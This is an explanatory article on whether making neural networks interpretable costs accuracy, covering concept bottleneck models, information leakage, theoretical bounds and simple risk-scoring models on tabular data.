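# Does Making a Neural Network Interpretable Cost Accuracy?

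## What an interpretable network is, and the two claims about its price

In machine learning, the accuracy-interpretability trade-off is the supposed rule that a model whose reasoning people can follow will predict less accurately than one whose reasoning they can't. Statisticians were discussing it by 1999. It matters most in settings such as hospitals and courts, where wrong predictions hurt people, because a buyer who believes the rule will accept a model no one can understand in order to get accurate predictions. Researchers still disagree about whether the trade-off is a general law or only a result of the datasets and models that people happened to compare.

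### Opaque networks and interpretable ones

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. For example, the input might be the brightness of every pixel in an X-ray, and the output a grade of disease. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. To set the weights, engineers collect examples with known correct answers, called labels, run them through the network, measure the error, and use an algorithm to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large network has millions or billions of weights.

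Accuracy on the examples used for this fitting is called training accuracy, and it is a poor guide to accuracy on new examples. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, give the extreme case of a look-up table that stores every training example. It gets all of them right but has no predictive power on new ones. Researchers therefore hold back part of the data and measure accuracy on that part. The dispute is about this measure, called test accuracy.

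An opaque model is one trained only for performance, with no restriction meant to help people understand it. Its code may still be public. Gambhir and colleagues compare such a model to a pseudo-random number generator, whose output a person could work out in principle but never does in practice.

There are two ways to deal with a network's opacity. One is to leave the network as it is and produce a "post-hoc" explanation after training. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output. The other is to build an interpretable architecture, a model whose structure its designers restrict so that a person can follow how it reaches its output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable architectures in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She points out that a perfectly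 faithful explanation would be the original model, so every separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. A saliency map, for example, shows where the evidence is but not what the network did with it. In her example, the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same photograph of a dog look much the same.

Post-hoc explanations have the clear advantage of not affecting classification accuracy, as *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes, because they don't change the underlying model. The question of whether interpretability lowers accuracy arises only when someone restricts the model itself.

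### Concepts and the bottleneck

One popular restriction forces a network to decide through a list of concepts, which are properties with human names, such as "bone spur" or "curved beak", that engineers train it to detect. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form and introduced it with the example of a radiologist who grades knee arthritis alongside a machine. She might want to know whether the machine's grade depends on a narrow joint space, or to tell it that a bone spur is present and see whether the grade changes. She can't do either with an ordinary network, because it goes straight from pixels to grade.

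A concept bottleneck model (CBM) works in two steps. A network *g* takes the X-ray *x* and produces concept scores, *g*(*x*), for ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A label predictor *f* then turns those scores into the severity grade, *f*(*g*(*x*)). The label predictor receives only the ten scores, not the X-ray, so the grade can be traced to them. One might expect this restriction to make the grade less accurate, because if the ten findings omit something that matters, the label predictor cannot recover it from scores that measure only those findings.

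The design lets a user correct the model's concept scores, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. Suppose the radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image. She replaces its score with the correct value, and the label predictor computes a new grade. Researchers simulate this at test time by replacing predicted concepts with true ones and checking whether the label prediction improves. An improvement doesn't show that the concept causes the disease, because the intervention changes only a number inside the model. Swelling may help to predict arthritis, and correcting its score may make the predicted grade more accurate, even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the disease. Interventions also depend on the scores tracking the findings they are named after, so Koh and colleagues report concept accuracy separately from label accuracy.

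Networks trained to predict labels directly from pixels soon outperformed older models of this kind, which were built around 2009 to recognise faces and animals. Koh and colleagues attribute the perceived trade-off between accuracy and the use of concepts to that result.

### The slope and the myth

The most widely copied statement of the trade-off comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals issued on August 10, asserts "an inherent tension between machine learning performance (predictive accuracy) and explainability". It says that often the methods that perform best, such as deep learning (networks with many layers), are the least explainable, while the most explainable, such as decision trees (flow charts of simple questions), are less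 accurate.

The next day the programme's manager illustrated the idea for prospective bidders with a slide in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). The slide plots about fifteen techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability, with accuracy falling as explainability rises. It labels explainability "notional", and the positions are not based on measurements. It also labels the techniques "today", because the programme existed to fund new ones that would be easier to explain and still perform well. The programme's documents therefore contain two separate claims, that accuracy and explainability are inherently in tension and that the more explainable methods of 2016 were less accurate.

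In 2019, Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* with slightly softer wording, saying that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. The same year, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues drew the slope again in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions, but attached conditions. They expect the trade-off when the pattern to be learned is complex, the data cover a wide range of values, and there is enough data to train a complex model. They accept that more complex models need not be more accurate on well-structured data with good features. By contrast, *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) opens by stating without qualification that the tension exists.

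Gambhir and colleagues have a current version of the chart that replaces accuracy on the vertical axis with expressivity, the range of functions a model can approximate. They call the loss of expressivity a fundamental cost of interpretable models. This is nearly true by definition, since restricting a model means there are some functions it can't approximate. But accuracy falls only if the task needs one of those functions. They advise choosing the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough.

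Rudin calls the idea of a *necessary* trade-off a myth. She objects that the chart of this trade-off has no units on its axes, doesn't come from any dataset, and gives no indication of which algorithms would reproduce it. For tables with meaningful columns, the kind of data she knows best, she holds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. For images, she grants that deep learning brought major gains, and claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. She allows that some high-stakes application may require a complete black box, but says she has not yet encountered one in healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability or financial risk.

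She says that interpretability takes expert knowledge of the field and, often, harder computation. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) restates her view as a trade-off between interpretability and efficiency, since interpretability requires specialist work, and adds that physicists disagree about it too. Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson wrote in 2018 that one should generally expect neural networks to lose performance when they are made interpretable.

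Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) later denied the trade-off more strongly in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, calling it "an artefact of model design". They describe language models that match opaque ones of similar size, but this result relies on a separate path for information the named concepts miss.

DARPA's "often" and Rudin's "not necessarily" can both be true. The two sides disagree about what a developer should expect before trying to build an interpretable model. Someone who expects interpretability to reduce accuracy starts with an opaque model and explains it later. Rudin complains that this belief has led many researchers not to try, in which case they never produce the evidence that would correct it.

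### What a "general tax" would be

Define the accuracy cost as the performance of the best comparable opaque model minus that of the interpretable one, on the same data and the same measure. A general tax would be a cost that no cleverness in design can avoid. People who assert or deny such a tax may have any of these claims in mind:

- The cost can never be negative, so the interpretable model at best ties. One fair comparison that the interpretable model wins is enough to refute this.
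- The cost is positive on every task. A single tie refutes it.
- The cost grows as models become more capable. No single comparison bears on this, which needs a series of matched pairs at increasing scale.

A short proof supports a narrower version of the claim that making a network interpretable never improves its accuracy. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) treats interpretability as a constraint on the set of models one may choose from. The best model in a smaller set can at most equal the best model in the larger set that contains it. But this holds only for the quantity the search minimises, and only if the search finds the best model. Engineers minimise error on the training data but care about error on the test data, and a constraint that stops a network from fitting chance patterns in the training examples can improve its test score. The proof also doesn't support the claim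 that interpretability always reduces accuracy. If one of the most accurate models satisfies the constraint, no accuracy is lost, and Fazelpour calls it a mistake to assume a loss in advance.

The DARPA chart compares different techniques at one moment, so it can't show whether the overhead of interpretability grows as models become more capable. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), from the company Guide Labs, addresses this directly. It describes interpretability as a "fixed tax", a small constant overhead that leaves the usual gains from scale intact. Developers can plan for a constant overhead, but one that grew with every generation of models would eventually push interpretable models out of serious use, even if it started small.

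### What makes a comparison fair

Most of the difficulty in measuring how much accuracy a network loses by being made interpretable lies in making the two models comparable. They should have the same training data, extra labels and amount of computing, and should be tuned equally thoroughly.

Extra training labels are easy to overlook, and they can hide some of the accuracy an interpretable network loses. On bird photographs, the best concept bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues trained misidentified 19.9% of the test birds, against 17.5% for a standard network, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. But the bottleneck model had learned from 112 annotated attributes, such as wing colour, while the standard network had learned from species names alone. When they trained an opaque network on both kinds of label, its error fell to 16.2% and the gap widened to 3.7 points. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck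 model had beaten the standard network, but training an opaque network on both kinds of label removed most of that lead and left a difference within the noise.

Computing time can distort a result as well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that GOSDT, a method that searches for very small decision trees, took up to a hundred times as long as ordinary decision-tree methods. Rudin argues that it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are inaccurate. The bias can also favor the interpretable model, when its inventors spend months tuning it and compare it with an untuned opaque baseline.

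Rudin has a deeper objection to comparing models on a fixed dataset. She argues that in real projects, people read the model, find faults in the data, fix them and train again, so interpretability ends up raising accuracy. This benefit is real, but it is separate from any accuracy lost by making a model interpretable, because anyone can also train an opaque model on the cleaned data.

### No unit for the other axis

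Interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no agreed measure. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that the word covers several distinct ideas. A model may be called interpretable because a person can work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time, because each of its parts makes sense alone, or because its training procedure comes with guarantees. A model can easily meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, and by the first, a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a readable part can mislead. In a simple linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

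Attempts to measure interpretability have produced odd results. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* mentions one set of criteria that ranked decision trees low, even though they are the textbook example of a readable model. Gunning and Aha think automatic scores are inadequate and that researchers have to test whether people can predict what the system will do, perform their task better with its explanations, and trust it when they should. Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability relative to a particular user, with a particular vocabulary and limited time, so the same model can be interpretable to a radiologist but not to her patient.

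A loss of accuracy therefore means little unless we know what kind of interpretability the designers gained in return. Interpretability can mean five rules that fit on a card, a hundred named concepts that people can correct, or a network with most of its connections cut, and there is no common scale for comparing them.

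## When a restriction on a model must cost accuracy: definitions and a worked example

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, leave "interpretable" undefined, which lets them prove theorems about how interpretability affects accuracy without needing an agreed way to measure it. They assume only that someone has judged each available model interpretable or not. They then ask what happens to accuracy when an engineer may choose only from the interpretable ones.

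### Interpretability as a restriction

Call the full set of models *H* and the interpretable subset *J*. For example, *H* might contain neural networks of every depth, and *J* only those with no layers between input and output, which are simple weighted sums. A model's risk is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues split the risk of a trained model into two parts. The approximation error, *A*, is the risk of the best model in the set, and more data can't reduce it. The estimation error, *E*, is the additional risk that comes from choosing a model on the evidence of a limited sample, in which a worse model may happen to look best. Enforcing interpretability changes the risk by

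[*A*(*J*) − *A*(*H*)] + [*E*(*J*) − *E*(*H*)].

The first bracket is never negative, by Fazelpour's argument about smaller sets. The second is often negative, because *J* contains fewer models that fit the training sample by luck. The interpretable model is more accurate if the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises.

The amount of training data limits how much more accurate an interpretable model can be than an unrestricted one. With *m* training examples, the estimation error is at most roughly proportional to √(*d*/*m*), where *d* is the VC dimension of the set of models, the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way. If *d* is finite, the estimation error goes to zero as *m* grows and only the approximation errors remain, so with unlimited data an interpretable model can at best match the unrestricted model's accuracy.

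A small example with coins shows both effects. The input is 23 independent fair coins, each worth 0 or 1. The label is 1 when at least two of the three coins C1, C2 and S are 1, and the other twenty coins have nothing to do with it. A learner that memorises whole inputs in a look-up table has 2²³ possible inputs to memorise, about 8.4 million. After 1,000 training examples, a new input is almost never one it has seen, so it guesses and is right half the time. The same learner restricted to C1, C2 and S has only eight possible inputs, sees each about 125 times, and is always right. Restricted to C1 and C2, it ignores a coin that matters but still gets 75%, which beats the unrestricted learner. With unlimited data, the unrestricted learner reaches 100%, while the learner with two coins stays at 75%.

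Neural networks generalise far better than look-up tables, so there is usually less overfitting for a restriction to remove than in this example. The formula doesn't show how much less, because it describes the worst case. A large network's VC dimension can also be far above the number of training examples, and the bound then allows any accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a trained model may do much better than the worst case.

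A restriction can also make a model harder to find even when it costs no accuracy. The label in the coin game is 1 when (C1 and C2) or (C1 and S) or (C2 and S), which is three short conditions joined by "or". Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find an accurate formula of this form when there are *n* coins instead of three and the three conditions are unknown. Every such formula is equivalent to a list of up to (2*n*)³ conditions joined by "and", which an efficient algorithm can learn. An engineer who insists on the short formula may therefore end up with a worse model, even though an accurate short one exists. This is one way to understand Rudin's remark that interpretable models often take harder computation.

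The framework is crude in some respects. It classifies each model as either interpretable or not, so it can't account for a model that a radiologist can follow but a patient can't.

### Sufficient and incomplete concept sets

In a concept bottleneck model, the restriction is that the label predictor receives the concepts and nothing else. Whether this has to cost accuracy depends on whether the concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the label. The formal condition is

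*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) = 0.

*Y* is the label, *X* is the input, and *C* is the true values of the concepts. The bar means "given". *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The condition means that once you know the concepts, also knowing the input doesn't reduce your uncertainty about the label. A concept set is sufficient if it meets this condition and incomplete if it doesn't.

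*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses the same condition and argues that real concept sets seldom meet it. Annotating concepts is expensive, and it is difficult to list in advance every property a future task will need. If a list of animal traits omits scales, for instance, reptiles are hard to identify from it.

From here on, we assume unlimited data. In the game without the twenty useless coins, the label predictor is always right when the concepts are C1, C2 and S. If S is removed, C1 and C2 still determine the label when they agree. When they differ, which happens half the time, the label equals S, so the label predictor can only guess. Its accuracy is therefore half of 100% plus half of 50%, or 75%. The remaining concepts leave out one bit of information about the label in half the cases and none in the other half, so *I*(*Y*; *X*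 | *C*) is half a bit.

A more powerful label predictor would not help, because it would still have to give the same answer, or the same probabilities for each answer if it chooses randomly, for every input in which C1 is 1 and C2 is 0. Half of those inputs have the label 1 and half have the label 0. The general result, called the data-processing inequality, is that a calculation on *C* can lose information about *Y* but can't add any.

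A sufficient concept set doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy. If the labels are noisy, it guarantees only that no opaque model, however large, can do better on the same data-generating process. An incomplete set doesn't always lower accuracy either. Suppose a patient with a certain finding has a disease with probability 60% or 90%, depending on a second finding that isn't on the list. The best guess is "disease" either way, so adding the second finding would improve the stated probability but not the accuracy of the guess.

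A designer who can't complete the list of concepts can still use it for the cases where it is enough. In the coin game, an interpretable rule could make the prediction when C1 and C2 agree, and an opaque model could make it when they differ. This would restore 100% accuracy, and half of the predictions would be fully traceable to the concepts. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* applies this idea to bird photographs. A decision tree over rounded concepts classifies 57% of the cases and defers the rest, and the combination matches a bottleneck model whose label predictor is a small neural network with 60,000 weights.

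### Poor detectors and simple label predictors

Accuracy can drop even when the concept set is sufficient. Suppose S is back on the list, but the network reads C1 correctly only 90% of the time, although the coin is in plain view. C1 affects the label only when C2 and S differ, which is half the time, so a 10% error rate on C1 produces a 5% error rate on the label, or 95% accuracy.

Or suppose the detectors are perfect but the label is the exclusive-or of the two coins, which is 1 when exactly one of C1 and C2 is 1. C1 and C2 are a sufficient set for this label. But designers often make the label predictor linear so that people can read its weights. A linear predictor multiplies each concept by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. To get the exclusive-or right, each coin's weight must exceed the threshold, and the threshold must be at least 0 because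 the total is 0 when both coins are 0. The sum of the two weights then exceeds the threshold too, so the predictor wrongly outputs 1 when both coins are 1. A linear predictor can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, which limits its accuracy to 75%.

These are three separate sources of cost: missing concepts, misdetected concepts and a label predictor that is too simple. A developer can tell them apart by training extra models on the true concept values. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, do part of this when they train the label predictor separately on true concepts and take its accuracy as the most that this type of predictor can reach. If the developer also trains a flexible predictor on the true concepts, the whole accuracy cost breaks up as follows:

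- Missing concepts cost the accuracy of the opaque model minus that of the flexible predictor on true concepts.
- A simple label predictor costs the accuracy of the flexible predictor minus that of the simple one, both on true concepts.
- Misdetection costs the accuracy of the simple predictor on true concepts minus that of the finished model.

The intermediate terms cancel, so the three numbers add up to the accuracy cost. In the coin game they come out like this, in percentage points:

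| What the label predictor receives | Label | Accuracy | Missing concepts | Simple predictor | Misdetection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, C2, S | at least two are 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C1, C2 | at least two are 1 | 75% | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| C1 (right 90% of the time), C2, S | at least two are 1 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C1, C2, with a linear predictor | exactly one of C1, C2 is 1 | 75% | 0 | 25 | 0 |

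The remedies differ as well. More photographs might improve the detector for C1, but they would do nothing for a list without S.

### Leakage

So far the label predictor has received each concept as a 0 or a 1. Most concept bottleneck models instead pass on soft scores, continuous numbers meant to express the detector's confidence. Soft scores have the advantage of preserving the difference between 51% and 99% confidence, both of which would round to 1. But they can also carry information other than confidence.

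Take the incomplete list again, with C1 and C2 but not S, and let the soft score for C1 be

0.1 + 0.5·C1 + 0.3·S.

The score is 0.1 or 0.4 when C1 is 0, and 0.6 or 0.9 when C1 is 1. If an auditor rounds it at 0.5 to check the detector, it is right about C1 every time. Now let the label predictor output 1 when the score plus 0.4·C2 exceeds 0.7:

| C1 | S | Score for C1 | Total if C2 = 0 | Total if C2 = 1 |
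|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 → label 0 | 0.5 → label 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 → label 0 | 0.8 → label 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 → label 0 | 1.0 → label 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 → label 1 | 1.3 → label 1 |

All eight answers are correct, concept accuracy is also perfect, and the label predictor is linear. The model appears to use only C1 and C2, which by themselves allow at most 75% accuracy, but the decimals of C1 also encode S. In the breakdown above, missing concepts still reduce accuracy by 25 points, but misdetection now increases it by 25, so the net loss is zero.

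This is leakage, meaning that the score for a concept carries information about the label that the concept itself doesn't. Parisini and colleagues measure it by comparing how much mutual information the score and the true concept each have with the label. In the coin game, the true C1 carries 0.19 bits about the label and its score carries 0.5 bits.

Leakage also spoils interventions. Suppose C1 is 1 and the other two coins are 0. C1's score is 0.6, and the model correctly outputs 0. If a user sees that C1 is present and sets its score to 1, the output flips to 1, which is wrong. If users set C1 to its true value on every input, the label predictor just copies C1, and accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. Parisini and colleagues treat such a drop as certain evidence of leakage, but they warn that a model can leak and still respond well to interventions.

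Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, ran almost exactly this game on a real network. They drew three random numbers for each example, encoded them in seven input features, and set the label to 1 when at least two of the numbers were positive. An ordinary network that received the true signs of two of the numbers got 75% right. (They give the theoretical maximum as about 83%, but it is exactly 75%.) A bottleneck model with scores for the same two signs got more than 90% when they trained its detectors and label predictor together. Either score alone predicted the third sign fairly well, although the model had not been trained to detect that sign.

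Training can produce such a code without anyone designing it. When engineers train both parts of the model together, they minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error, where λ is a weight. Scoring a coin that is present as 0.6 instead of 1 raises the concept error a little, but if λ is small, the label error falls by more than the weighted concept error rises. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the objective, which requires each internal value to predict its concept but allows it to contain other information. Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduces leakage without eliminating it, and that the label training often fails if λ is too high.

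Leakage can still occur when the concept set is sufficient. In another of their experiments, the label was 1 when either of two concepts was present. Both concepts were on the list, but with a small λ the scores for one came to resemble the label more than the concept. Leakage can also make up for a label predictor that is too simple. In the exclusive-or game, suppose each coin's score is 0.1 + 0.5 times the coin + 0.3 times the label. Both scores still round correctly, and the linear rule "the scores add up to more than 1.25" gets every case right.

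Training the detectors first, without showing them the label, does not necessarily prevent this. Mahinpei and colleagues trained detectors for "is a four" and "is a five" on a dataset of handwritten digits with no fours or fives, then trained a label predictor to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true concepts are always 0 in this dataset, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the detector's boundary, so it carries some information about the image even when the concept is clearly absent. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect geometrically, as the detector projecting the image onto a few directions that preserve some of its structure.

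Rounding the scores prevents this kind of leakage, and Parisini and colleagues regard a model with rounded scores and separately trained parts as free of leakage by construction. Even then, high accuracy doesn't prove that the concepts mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the named concepts with 100 random yes-or-no divisions of the digit images. A label predictor told odd from even 78% of the time with rounded values and 92% of the time with soft scores. The 78% isn't leakage in the strict sense, since the random divisions themselves contain that information. But with enough concepts, a label predictor can do well even if their names have nothing to do with the task.

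Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault, and Espinosa Zarlenga defends a benign form of it for incomplete concept sets. But leakage makes it harder to measure the loss of accuracy from a restriction, because a leaky bottleneck model can match an opaque one even if decisions based on the named concepts would be less accurate.

### What theorists have proved

In the coin game, a restriction can lower accuracy by 25 points or not at all, depending on the label. The general theorems don't rule out any loss in that range.

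Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when a small decision tree can stand in for a complicated classifier such as a neural network. The tree may ask yes-or-no questions from a fixed stock, and its depth is the largest number of questions it asks about any one input. They assume that the classifier has two possible outputs and that the stock of questions has a finite VC dimension. They then prove that exactly one of these statements is true:

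- On some distribution of data, there is a level of accuracy that no tree can reach, whatever its size.
- Trees can get as close as you like on every distribution, but the accuracy you want doesn't tell you how deep the tree must be.
- A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

If the tree may use only C1 and C2, the "at least two" label falls under the first statement. If the tree may also use S, the label falls under the third, with a depth of three. For the second, Bressan and colleagues give the example of a disc in the plane, where each question is which side of a straight line a point is on. Straight cuts can approximate a circle, but it takes more of them when the data are concentrated more tightly around its edge. If there is an empty margin around the disc, a polygon fits into the gap and a fixed number of cuts is enough. Surprisingly, there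 are no intermediate cases, such as a depth that has to grow slowly as the required accuracy rises.

The theorem applies to any trained network with two outputs, but it is less informative about networks than it sounds. It guarantees that a suitable tree exists but doesn't show how to find it or how much data that would take. The fixed depth can also be enormous. A digital colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 brightness values, and a tree can determine each one exactly with eight questions. Every two-way classifier of such images therefore falls under the third statement, with a depth of at most about 1.2 million, and no one could follow a tree that deep. The theorem also covers every possible distribution of data, whereas a developer cares about one, on which a shallow tree might work well even if it fails on others.

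The other well-known results quantify how much a restriction worsens the result in a different task, clustering. A clustering algorithm sorts unlabelled points into *k* groups, each with a centre. *k*-medians minimises the sum of the distances from the points to their centres, and *k*-means minimises the sum of the squared distances. The best groups usually have slanted boundaries that depend on all the features, such as age, weight and height. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) restricts the groups to those defined by a decision tree with one leaf per group, where each question is about a single feature, such as "is age below 40?". The price of explainability is the sum for the best such tree divided by the sum for the best unrestricted clustering, on the dataset where this ratio is largest.

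Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* that for *k*-medians the price is at most 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k*−1)). This is about 3.8 for ten groups, and for large *k* it grows like the natural logarithm of *k*. Their method starts from the centres of a good unrestricted clustering and makes random cuts, using only cuts that separate some of the centres, until each centre has its own leaf. A point adds to the cost only when a cut separates it from its nearest centre, and they bound how much this adds on average. The bound is nearly the best possible, because they also construct datasets on which no tree of this kind does appreciably better. For *k*-means, the price is much higher, at least proportional to *k* and at most proportional to *k* ln ln *k*. Argov and Wagner (2025) report in *SpEx* that the small gap between these two bounds was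 still open.

This loss is unavoidable on those datasets, but they are a worst case. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) reports that the price was close to 1 in experiments on several real datasets, which means almost no loss. The price also depends entirely on which questions count as interpretable. Argov and Wagner mention a variant that allows slanted cuts, each combining several features. These trees can reproduce any *k*-means clustering exactly, so there is no loss, but they are arguably harder to read.

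None of the clustering bounds carries over to neural networks. The bounds compare sums of distances, not error rates, and clustering has no labels to predict. A network with a concept layer can also compute a concept such as "bone spur" from thousands of pixels at once, which a tree limited to one feature per split cannot do.

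## Risk scores and other table data: simple models that match complex ones

The best evidence that an interpretable model can match an opaque one comes from tables where each row is a person and each column has a plain meaning, such as age, income or number of previous arrests. Rudin's "myth" argument rests mainly on such data. Tables are an easier case than X-rays because the columns already have human names, so no network has to detect them. The opaque model also usually gets the same columns as the interpretable one, so a missing column makes both less accurate and doesn't add to the gap between them. With plenty of data, the interpretable model can then do worse only if it combines the columns too simply.

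### Rule lists and point scores

US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. Computing it takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- any age with more than three prior offences.

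For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of true and false positives and negatives were similar to those of COMPAS.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules. It searches for the list that minimises the share of training examples misclassified plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces training error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking each one, and it finished in under a minute on the Florida data.

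The comparison with COMPAS is a weak test of the trade-off, though. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published the formula. The result suggests that courts don't need a secret formula, but it doesn't measure the difference in accuracy between three rules and the best opaque model. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, which found interpretable and standard machine-learning methods about equally accurate at predicting reoffending, for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

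Doctors and criminologists have long used another simple format, the scoring system, in which a person adds up a few whole-number points. One of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within three years of release from five items. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests, adds one point for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. The other two items also concern prior arrests. A total of *s* means a risk of 1/(1 + *e*^(1−*s*)). A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73%.

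This is a form of logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the columns into a probability. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to give inaccurate scores, so the RiskSLIM algorithm searches directly for the best whole-number weights. One of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months trying to find such weights by hand.

Rudin's evidence on credit comes from a 2018 contest in which the scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Her team entered an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on that dataset. In her earlier work on New York's power grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same fixed data differed by at most 1%.

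Such results are not new. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of test datasets. Simple models could still lose several per cent of that predictive power, which could matter a lot to a lender with a million customers.

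### Why a good simple model might exist

Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within some margin θ of the lowest achievable. If the best model is wrong on 30% of the training examples and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 31% of them.

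Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose a complex model class contains 100,000 models, 1% of them are in the Rashomon set, and 526 models drawn at random from the class count as simple. The chance that none of the simple models is in the set is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models were in the set, about 5,200 would have to be simple to keep that chance at 0.5%.

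Real simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, and Semenova and her co-authors call this example artificial. Their main theorem replaces the random draw with two conditions:

- Every complex model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, meaning that their outputs differ by at most some small amount δ.
- A small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its error.

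If a complex model is far enough inside the set that every model within δ of it is also in the set, then the simple model close to it is in the set too. A large set contains many such neighbourhoods that don't overlap, each with a different simple model.

The exclusive-or game shows what happens when the first condition fails. The label is 1 when exactly one of two coins is 1, and we add twenty coins that don't affect it. A huge number of functions of these 22 coins are right at least 99% of the time, because a function can be wrong on any small set of inputs and still reach 99%. But none of these functions is linear or close to linear, because no linear rule is right more than 75% of the time.

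Mathematicians have proved for some pairs of model classes that the simple ones can approximate the complex ones, but Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are not easy to verify for the methods and datasets people use. They suggest checking instead whether several standard algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is worth the computing time. This heuristic can fail, as in the exclusive-or game, where large trees and neural networks can all reach 100% but a linear model cannot.

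### What noise adds

Whether someone is arrested within two years depends partly on events that no column records, such as whether they find a job. Two people with identical rows can therefore have different labels, and this randomness is called label noise. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise leads to simple models in four steps:

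1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
2. Models therefore do worse on new data than on their training data.
3. An analyst who notices this gap switches to a simpler class of models, which does better on new data.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one, so an even simpler good model may exist.

Label noise makes the difference in accuracy between two models smaller and harder to detect. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of cases and a simpler one on 12%, and then someone flips a random 20% of the labels. The first model's error rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the second's to 27.2%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, while the standard error of each measurement on 1,000 test cases grows from about 0.9 points to 1.4.

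Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove the first step for several kinds of noise and support the second with an upper bound on the gap between training and test error. For the third, they added noise to four real datasets and found that the best decision tree depth, chosen by testing on held-out data, fell as the noise increased. For the fourth, they found that the share of models that were near-best shrank on 19 datasets as the models became more complex. They also added up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets, and the number of near-best small trees rose on average.

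They acknowledge that the link between noise and the size of the Rashomon set rests mostly on experiments. The third step also depends on the amount of data, because a large enough sample can support a complex model even when the labels are noisy. The final move to an even simpler model needs the same closeness condition as before.

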